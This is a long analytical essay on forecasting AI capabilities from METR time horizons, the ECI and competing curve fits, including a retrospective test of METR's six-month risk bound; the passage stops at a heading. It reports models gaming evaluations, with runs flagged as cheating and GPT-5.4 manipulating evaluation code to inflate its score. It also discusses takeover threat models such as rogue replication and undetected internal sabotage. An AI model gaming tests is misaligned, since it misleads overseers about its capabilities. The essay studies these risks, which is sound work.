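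If progress has followed a straight line on some scale for years, a forecaster can extend the line without claiming that the scale measures true capability. The forecast's reliability depends on whether a stable process produced the straight line or someone found a transformation that straightened the data. Only predictions of later models can distinguish these explanations. The six steps that stayed under the simple ECI limit after October 2025 modestly support the first, but progress may just have varied less than usual during that period.

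### What a saturated benchmark can rule out

Showing that a model lacks an ability requires tasks that it fails but a model with the ability would solve. A saturated benchmark has almost none left. Lee's example is MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so 93% is close to the highest score a model can legitimately get. A far more capable model would also score 93%, so the result still gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no longer gives an upper bound.

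METR's suite has a different ceiling problem, in which the upper end of the interval becomes very high instead of the scores bunching together at a maximum. The suite has five tasks of 16 hours or more. A model with a true success rate of 50% on such tasks would fail all five about 3% of the time and solve no more than one about 19% of the time. So even if the tasks were independent and equally hard, an evaluator could reject a 16-hour horizon with 95% confidence only if the model failed all five.

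Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. The model reached the top of the company's automated tests of whether it could replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who judged that it couldn't. Their judgement may well have been right, but it doesn't come with an error rate that anyone could apply to the next model.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody had data on Claude Mythos Preview at 95% or 99%. A stricter bar restores some precision. In the invented example with twenty eight-hour tasks, going from 14 successes to 16 raises the 50% horizon from 30 hours to 280, but the 80% horizon only from 3.5 hours to 8. The 80% figure may be the better guide for a customer who needs reliable work. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can't rely on it in the same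 way, because a system that fails half its attempts can often try again.

Adding harder tasks is the more direct remedy, but it is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. METR nevertheless added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on press coverage of the update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a suite's longest tasks are four times as long as the current horizon, the horizon would reach them in a little over seven months at that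 pace.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

Even a precise horizon would describe only benchmark tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that such horizons greatly overstate what AI systems do in actual research. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on AI agents working inside the companies. He found that the agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI number includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

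METR had expected some of this gap. It times generally skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

The kind of task probably accounts for much of the variation. Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other agents and seldom punish mistakes. On the messier half of METR's original tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, though those models date from early 2025 or before. Newer results are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,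 and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Naam's further claim, that the gap is widening, is less secure. It is based on OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that success rates rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place those groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw a logistic curve through them for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's rate. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16.

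A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% values extend it from hours down to minutes. Still, it suggests how both sides could be reading the data correctly. Agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, which flattened the curve, so whether progress looks fast or slow depends on the success rate chosen.

There are other reasons to doubt Naam's conclusion. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, a caveat also reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could also hide progress if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve. Agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing code for running models, so a shift from one to the other would move the average even if the agents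 stayed the same.

A METR researcher had already described errors in the opposite direction in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. On some very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, agents did work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Such projects are unusually easy to check, and they don't refute Naam's figures for ordinary research, but they make it hard to treat a horizon as an upper limit on everything a model can do.

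Outsiders can't yet repeat Naam's comparison for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If Naam is right about the level, a bound in benchmark hours is cautious about the research that agents can do today, but it could still miss a jump in that research. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If better tools or training on messier work made up half of those doublings, the length of real tasks that agents handle would rise almost sixfold without any change in the benchmark trend.

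## What curve fitting shows about breaks in the trend

METR's time-horizon data support three quite different growth rates, depending on the date at which the trend line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | ×3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | ×6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | ×17 |

METR (2026) published all three doubling times with its January revision. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, had reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Adding newer models has hardly changed the first two January figures. Poleg, who tracks METR's published fits, lists doubling times of 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026.

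The 95% interval is 162 to 223 days for the full series and 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, so the two don't overlap. Neither interval accounts for the error from choosing a bad start date.

Forecasters choose the start date for their own reasons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 131-day figure because it better matches the period in which people have applied frontier models to research. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at a doubling every 3.5 months. Its author expected a return to the seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) used a sizeable share of computing budgets. That hadn't happened by METR's November 2026 update, which has the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also sees two trends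 and advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current level, but the slope depends on the start date.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration was more systematic. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no external tools.

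Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line. The second was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The third was a line with at most one bend, whose position the software chose. The other five were smooth curves that accelerate, from a very gentle one to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

A curve with more parameters will almost always fit past data better, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date and measured its error on models from the following six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated this. For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, and checked whether leaving out a few observations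 would change which curve predicted best.

The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off gain over the others and then improved two to three times as fast, so the trend both jumped and accelerated in 2024. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted about as well on individual measures, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

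A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 scores best. Epoch suggests this is because laboratories have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

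### A split chosen after the event

Epoch fitted its curves only to earlier scores, but the people who chose the curves could see the later scores. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and a forecaster who wanted to sort models into two groups could just as well have sorted them by whether they accepted images. Epoch included the reasoning split in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had mattered. No one could have used the split to forecast the break, although it describes the break well.

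Recognising the break just after it happened would not have helped a forecaster much. By December 2024 OpenAI had released three reasoning models: o1-preview, o1-mini and o1. A line through their ECI scores rises by 28 points a year and reaches 171 by December 2025. Extending the older trend of 6 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 139. The frontier was actually at about 155, so both forecasts would have missed by about 16 points.

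Epoch notes that laboratories began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the data can't show which change caused the break in the trend.

### A flat stretch in the scale

A bend in a trend can also come from the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship take any smooth rising shape, and their model predicted held-out results better.

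Researchers found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's frontier moved through this range between May 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. The trend seemed to speed up over the same period, so the acceleration could look like an artefact.

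Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results counts against that explanation. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption had in effect smoothed over the flat stretch. The faster rise from 2024 therefore also appears in the ability estimates, and the corrected horizons, rather than METR's, exaggerate the gains in that range.

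### How soon a faster trend becomes visible

Ho and colleagues used the method behind the ECI to make what they call a naive forecast. Extending the rate of 0.55 units a year, they projected a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They also tried the method from September 2024, which they picked as the worst possible date because reasoning models were just being introduced. That forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

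Including models from before 2023 made the forecast worse. The estimated rate fell to 0.42 units a year, and the method underestimated the following year by more. The interval also narrowed, from 0.45–0.67 to 0.37–0.46, so the estimate was more precise even though the rate it described no longer applied.

Ho and colleagues then tested how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which capability suddenly began to rise faster, for example twice as fast from the start of 2027. Their example settings had about 60 models a year, each tested on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio (the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it) passed a threshold.

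With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months if every model accelerated. Increasing the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. But in generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The researchers recommend the method only for flagging periods that deserve a closer look.

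The curve fitted to the real data bends in April 2024, when the rate rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. With a threshold of two, the method would not have reported this acceleration, even with more than a year of later scores.

The bend also comes five months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model. This might mean that progress sped up for some other reason, but it could also be a result of the geometry. If the two pieces of the line have to meet, the fit can't jump, and it has to start climbing early to reach the higher level. For a jump of size J at time T, with slopes s₁ before and s₂ after, the two pieces meet at

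T − J / (s₂ − s₁)

The ECI rises by roughly 6 points a year before the bend and 14 points a year after it. A jump of 3.3 points in September 2024 would be enough to make the fitted bend fall in April.

### A predicted plateau

Growth could also break downward. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. A sigmoid rises almost exponentially at first, is nearly straight in the middle and then flattens towards a ceiling. Growth speeds up until the inflection point and slows down after it. METR's original paper had placed this point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

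A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time put o3's horizon at 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5's at 138 minutes in August. The fitted curve typically misses the data by only about five minutes, so its inflection point must be near two hours and its ceiling near four. METR's intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview start at 5 and 8.5 hours, so both lie entirely above that ceiling.

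The close fit was partly due to how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised squared errors in minutes, so the fit depended mostly on the last few models and hardly at all on the earliest, whose horizons were only seconds long. Over a short period, almost any growth looks straight. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a doubling the same weight at any length. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

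Their second model is more interesting, because it explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It treats a model's horizon as a product:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues model base capability and reasoning with separate sigmoids, setting the reasoning term to zero for models without it. They prove that a product of k evenly spaced sigmoids, one per technology, grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. A new technology can keep the product growing when an earlier one flattens out. In their fit, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, they expected a plateau unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

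They calculated that this model and METR's exponential would give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026 and then diverge. The last model in their data had a horizon of 173 minutes, and doubling every 196 days from there gives about 6.4 hours by that date. Months earlier, even the low end of Claude Mythos Preview's interval was above that level. Frontier models had therefore exceeded both forecasts before the two were expected to diverge. METR's November update also shows no plateau.

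That doesn't refute the general idea that progress consists of overlapping S-curves. A new method in 2026 would be consistent with it. But any continued growth could then count as evidence of another breakthrough, so testing the theory requires an independent way to recognise one. Ge and colleagues leave it to people with knowledge of the field to judge whether to expect the next breakthrough.

### Four curves that fit equally well

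The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests which shapes of trend the data can rule out. It uses a Bayesian model that estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI model and the trend in ability together. It compares four shapes for the trend: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

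| Trend in ability | Reaches one-month tasks | Reaches 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

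The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, each calculated as if its own curve were correct. For both task lengths, the quadratic's average date is earlier than the start of the straight line's interval. The author warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it. The author refitted the curves to the longer record and found that they still fit about equally well. But the early models produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fit well, and the author did not try a line with a break. So the post shows that METR's data can't distinguish between several smooth extrapolations, which is compatible with Epoch's finding that a broken line describes the past better.

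Later results have helped only a little in choosing between the curves. The straight line implied a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, and METR's November figure of 3.6 months is just below that interval. This slightly favours the accelerating curves, though METR had also changed its tasks. The S-curve isn't clearly ruled out either, since the frontier, at about one working week, is still short of the one-month mark.

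### One year ahead

Far-future forecasts will disagree, but a bound usually covers a year or less. Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours and applied each of METR's doubling times for one year.

| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid of Ge and colleagues | under 4 hours |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 19 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 37 hours |
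| Doubling time since 2024 | 93 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* makes a similar calculation with the 2019–2025 trend and gets somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. If the working-week tasks reported for GPT-6 Astra take roughly 40 hours, the middle doubling time gave the closest forecast. But METR had changed its tasks by then, so the match may be partly luck.

Scatter around a fitted trend gives a narrower range than the forecasts in the table. METR's January revision includes new estimates for five record-setting models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. A line fitted to them doubles every 90 days, and the models scatter around it with a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Within two standard deviations of the line, the highest value is 3.7 times the lowest. In the table, the highest exponential forecast is 4.8 times the lowest, and including the sigmoid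 raises the ratio to about 24. Five models are too few to measure scatter well, so a cautious forecaster would allow for more.

Whether scatter or the choice of start date matters more also depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Scatter around a line stays about the same size, while lines fitted from different start dates have different slopes and keep moving apart. After six months, the highest exponential forecast is only 2.2 times the lowest, so scatter still matters more. The choice of start date begins to matter more after about ten months.

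On the ECI, where thirteen record-holders give a firmer estimate, two standard deviations of scatter around the trend equal 2.4 points. If the rate of progress fell from 14 points a year to its old value of 6, the frontier after a year would be 8 points below the current trend. If the rate doubled again, as it roughly did in 2024, the frontier would be 14 points above the trend. A bound based only on scatter around the current trend would not cover either outcome.

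### A check outside benchmarks

If AI systems have become much more capable, discovery outside benchmarks might speed up too. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in slope in public records of discoveries, using January 2026 as the date when an effect of AI might appear.

The clearest change was in software security. People reported 9 vulnerabilities in the data-transfer program cURL in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, about eight times the earlier rate. The count for the encryption library OpenSSL rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. These numbers may overstate the change in capability, since companies have also spent far more on looking for vulnerabilities. The more severe categories generally grew less, as did the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited.

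Mathematics has probably accelerated as well, but METR found it hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Lists of famous open problems are too short to show a trend, although mathematicians working with AI solved several of these problems in 2026.

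Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven records of optimisation, including the speed of training small neural networks and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. This is puzzling if AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, because these results are very easy to check. They suggest that differences in spending, in how well the problems suit AI, and in the quality of the records might explain it. They also think it plausible that AI laboratories are finding more efficient algorithms and keeping them secret, in which case the public record would not show the acceleration.

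## METR's six-month upper bound and what followed

In November 2025 METR used past progress to judge how much risk OpenAI might create over the next six months. OpenAI had given it early access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. From this it projected how far OpenAI's models might get by April 2026, and concluded that even the top of the projected range was too low for the dangers it was assessing. METR published its figures on 19 November, before it could measure any of the models they applied to, so the releases of the next six months can be used to test the argument from past variation.

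### How METR calculated the bound

METR first checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend. Its result fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, and within the 95% intervals of both. Since the trend seemed to be holding, METR projected it forward in three steps.

1. It resampled its data with a hierarchical bootstrap. In a later note on its methods, METR (2026) explains that this means drawing task families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Some tasks turn up several times in a sample and others not at all. Each sample gives a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
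2. It extended a trend line from each sample, using that sample's horizon and growth rate. It started each line 60 days before the model's release, to allow for earlier internal use.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the lines.

This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, about five times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR believed that most similar methods would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as the cautious figure in the rest of its argument.

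The 60-day shift raises the projected horizon moderately, by a factor of 1.2 if the doubling time is seven months and 1.4 if it is four months. METR chose 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything about the real gap. OpenAI later shared confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit.

### What the interval included

The bound allowed for uncertainty about both the growth rate and the starting level. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes and including the shift, a seven-month doubling time leads to about 5.3 hours by mid-April and a four-month doubling time to about 8.8 hours. Starting from 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interval, the same rates lead to 11.4 and 19 hours. Uncertainty about the starting level therefore contributed at least as much to the bound as uncertainty about the growth rate.

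METR describes no step that accounts for the scatter of new models around the trend. Each bootstrap sample produces a possible trend line, and METR takes the percentile across those lines, so the result is closer to a confidence interval for the trend than to a prediction interval for a model. If we add the scatter in METR's January data, about half a doubling, as an independent error to the spread implied by METR's figures, the upper limit rises to between 17 and 20 hours. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the 20-hour figure was the better one to rely on.

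METR excluded trend breaks caused by, for example, an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. Its evidence that no break was coming was mostly assurances from OpenAI. The company told METR that the measured capabilities were consistent with the growth of its effective training compute, and that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these statements, and it pointed out that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

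The bound also depended on how METR scored a small number of runs. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 and marked them as failures. METR had good reasons to disqualify the cheating, but counting successful cheats as successes would have raised the model's horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. If METR had also dropped seven tasks that seemed faulty, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes. The same fivefold growth from that level would give a bound of about 26 hours, roughly double METR's.

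METR also tried to estimate the longest horizon its tasks could measure. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. METR took this as a lower limit on the range of its suite, though it warned that choosing the luckiest agent for each task inflates the result. The bound for April was thus close to the longest horizon METR had shown it could measure. If OpenAI had reached a 20-hour horizon, the November tasks might not have shown it clearly.

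### From hours to a judgement of low risk

METR relied on several further claims to connect its bound on software tasks to its conclusion about catastrophe. It considered two dangers: a more than tenfold acceleration of AI research, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and defends the resources to keep itself running without human help.

An agent with a 50% horizon below 20 hours should fail more than half of the tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours. One of METR's examples of such a task was rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of the day-long tasks in its suite.

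The next claim was that agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that experienced open-source developers in its randomised trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

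METR also argued that the time needed to check agents' work limits how much they can speed up research. If a person needs 10% of the original working time to review and correct an agent's code, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold even if the agent writes the code instantly. METR thought detailed review would take longer than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents reliable enough to work almost unsupervised. It expected rogue replication to be even harder, because an agent would have to complete complex operations while law enforcement or fraud teams tried to stop it.

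METR concluded that on-trend agents OpenAI developed in the next six months would pose a very low risk of AI takeover. The argument about checking is persuasive because it doesn't depend much on the exact horizon. The claim about real-world performance is less secure, because METR had observed the gap in agents with horizons of an hour or two and applied it to agents with horizons perhaps ten times as long. The bootstrap does not cover the uncertainty from this additional extrapolation.

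METR also never stated at what horizon the dangers would begin, only that 20 hours was below what it considered necessary, so a 25-hour model would have exceeded the bound without showing that the judgement of low risk was wrong. A model below the bound could also have been dangerous in a way METR hadn't assessed. For example, METR had covered sabotage inside AI companies for GPT-5 but left it out here because it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to include.

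### OpenAI's models up to April 2026

METR measured three newer OpenAI models in the period. The table also includes Anthropic's models, which the bound did not cover. All the horizons except Claude Mythos Preview's are central estimates on the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, with METR's March correction applied.

| Model | Added to METR's tracker | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4 February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
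| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 20 February 2026 | about 5.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 10 April 2026 | about 5.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 19 December 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

All three OpenAI models stayed below half of 13 hours 25 minutes. Without the 60-day shift, which allows for unreleased models, a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives 4.4 hours for a model released in mid-April, and a four-month doubling time gives 6.2 hours. OpenAI's results were therefore close to the central projection. They support the assumption that the trend would continue, but they are weak evidence of whether the 97.5th percentile was set correctly.

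The bound and the results are not quite on the same scale, because METR changed its tasks in January and corrected its modelling in March. These revisions changed recent models' horizons, and applying the same changes to the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes gives an equivalent of 12 to 21 hours. OpenAI's three models are well below that range, so the revisions don't affect the comparison for them.

Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item about METR's preliminary results, puts GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours if manipulating the evaluation code counts as success. METR counted such runs as failures when it calculated the bound, so the comparable figure for GPT-5.4 is 5.7 hours. But the 13-hour figure also matters for an upper limit on capability.

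A more serious problem is that in May 2026 METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model most likely to have exceeded the bound. The Decoder reported that month that GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview in simulations of multi-stage attacks on corporate networks. METR uses different tasks, so a similar result in those simulations doesn't imply a similar horizon.

The 60-day shift also brings models released after April into the test. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and if OpenAI had already been using the model internally for 60 days, it existed by 27 April. With standard scoring, METR (2026) put the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, which is below the bound, but the interval of 5 to 40 hours extends to about three times the bound. The estimate also depends heavily on how METR treats cheating, so it is too uncertain to show whether OpenAI's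 internal models were still below the bound that spring.

### The rest of the frontier

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month that METR published its bound. METR first estimated Claude's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, almost 1.8 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a confidence interval that reached 21 hours. METR therefore couldn't rule out that a model already on the market exceeded the upper limit it had projected for OpenAI in April.

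METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, an hour above the bound. Within two weeks, on 3 March, METR corrected it to just under 12 hours, which is below the bound. The correction removed a penalty on steep success curves. That penalty had made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the estimates for the strongest models.

Other reasonable choices lower the estimate further. With private tasks only, METR found a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from a few public AI-research tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR regarded the scores as legitimate. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths lowers the figure from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stressed that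 this correction is very uncertain. Most alternatives put Claude Opus 4.6 below 13 hours 25 minutes, but its interval includes values on both sides of that figure.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest candidate for exceeding the bound. METR evaluated an early version in March, before the April date, and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval starting at 8.5 hours. If the lower half of that interval follows a bell curve on a log scale, the chance that the true horizon was below the original bound of 13 hours 25 minutes is at most about 30%, so the model probably exceeded it. It is unclear whether the model exceeded the same bound on the new suite, because that bound might be anywhere from 12 to 21 hours and the estimate is near the upper limit of what the suite can measure.

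None of this contradicts METR's claim, because METR estimated the growth rate from OpenAI's models and projected forward from an OpenAI model. If it had started from Claude Opus 4.5 and allowed the same fivefold growth, the bound for April would have been about 24 hours, and the central estimate of "at least 16 hours" would have been compatible with it. A bound for the whole frontier has to start from the best model from any company, and which model is best can change within days of publication.

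METR's measurement errors make the Anthropic results look more surprising than the intervals suggest. The November bound of 13 hours 25 minutes allowed for the possibility that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much more capable than its measured 2 hours 42 minutes indicated. But METR tested later models on many of the same tasks, so much of that error would have carried over to their scores. The bound was therefore a generous forecast of those scores. OpenAI's scores stayed far below it, but two Anthropic models reached or approached it within four months.

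### How the GPT-5 report had set its limit

In August 2025 METR had made a similar assessment for GPT-5 without naming a date or a number of hours. It judged that "further incremental development" was unlikely to pose the risks it was examining. It defined this as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important changes to the model's architecture or to what it could access.

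By METR's estimates at the time, a further step of that size would reach 3.4 hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well within that limit. The January 2026 revision raised the estimates of both the step and GPT-5's horizon, which nearly doubled the limit to 6.3 hours even though the models had not changed.

The GPT-5 formulation also had a logical weakness, which METR acknowledged in November. If a later model made a bigger advance, it would not count as incremental, and the claim would remain true. The definition therefore specified which improvements METR considered safe, but not whether, or for how long, OpenAI would stay within them. To avoid this circularity, METR decided that future assessments should define their scope by inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power. That change made the November bound testable, because anyone could compare 13 hours 25 minutes by April with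 the models that appeared.

### METR's assessments after the suite filled up

METR's later published assessments no longer centre on a bound of this kind. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had relied on a small survey of its staff. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Evidence about a model that people have used for months gives little warning about the next one, and METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that could serve as a leading indicator.

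METR still used the long-term trend in AI capabilities in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but for a different purpose. It had no reliable time horizon for the model, so it relied on the trend and OpenAI's other benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, and therefore did not expect it to enable fully automated AI research. METR gave no numerical limit for the following six months.

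In November METR measured a model, confirmed that it was on trend, and extrapolated from there. By June METR was using the trend as part of its evidence for what the current model could do. This is reasonable when the alternative is an estimate anywhere between 11 and 270 hours, but it weakens the check for a trend break, because METR can't detect a break by assuming that the model is near the trend. It had to rely on benchmark scores from OpenAI for that check instead.

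METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes investigating three questions. The first is whether a developer's internal incidents show signs of misalignment, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The second is whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught. The third is how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth within the company. An evaluator who can answer the third question might detect a change in the pace of progress before it appears in a released model's score. This requires internal evidence from developers, whereas anyone with METR's public data could have attempted the November extrapolation.

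## Anthropic's trend test and the acceleration of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began testing whether its models' rate of improvement had changed. It published the first result in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend, which could have been a one-off jump or the start of an acceleration. In November, after eleven weeks inside the company with access to scores for unreleased models, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

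### How the slope ratio works

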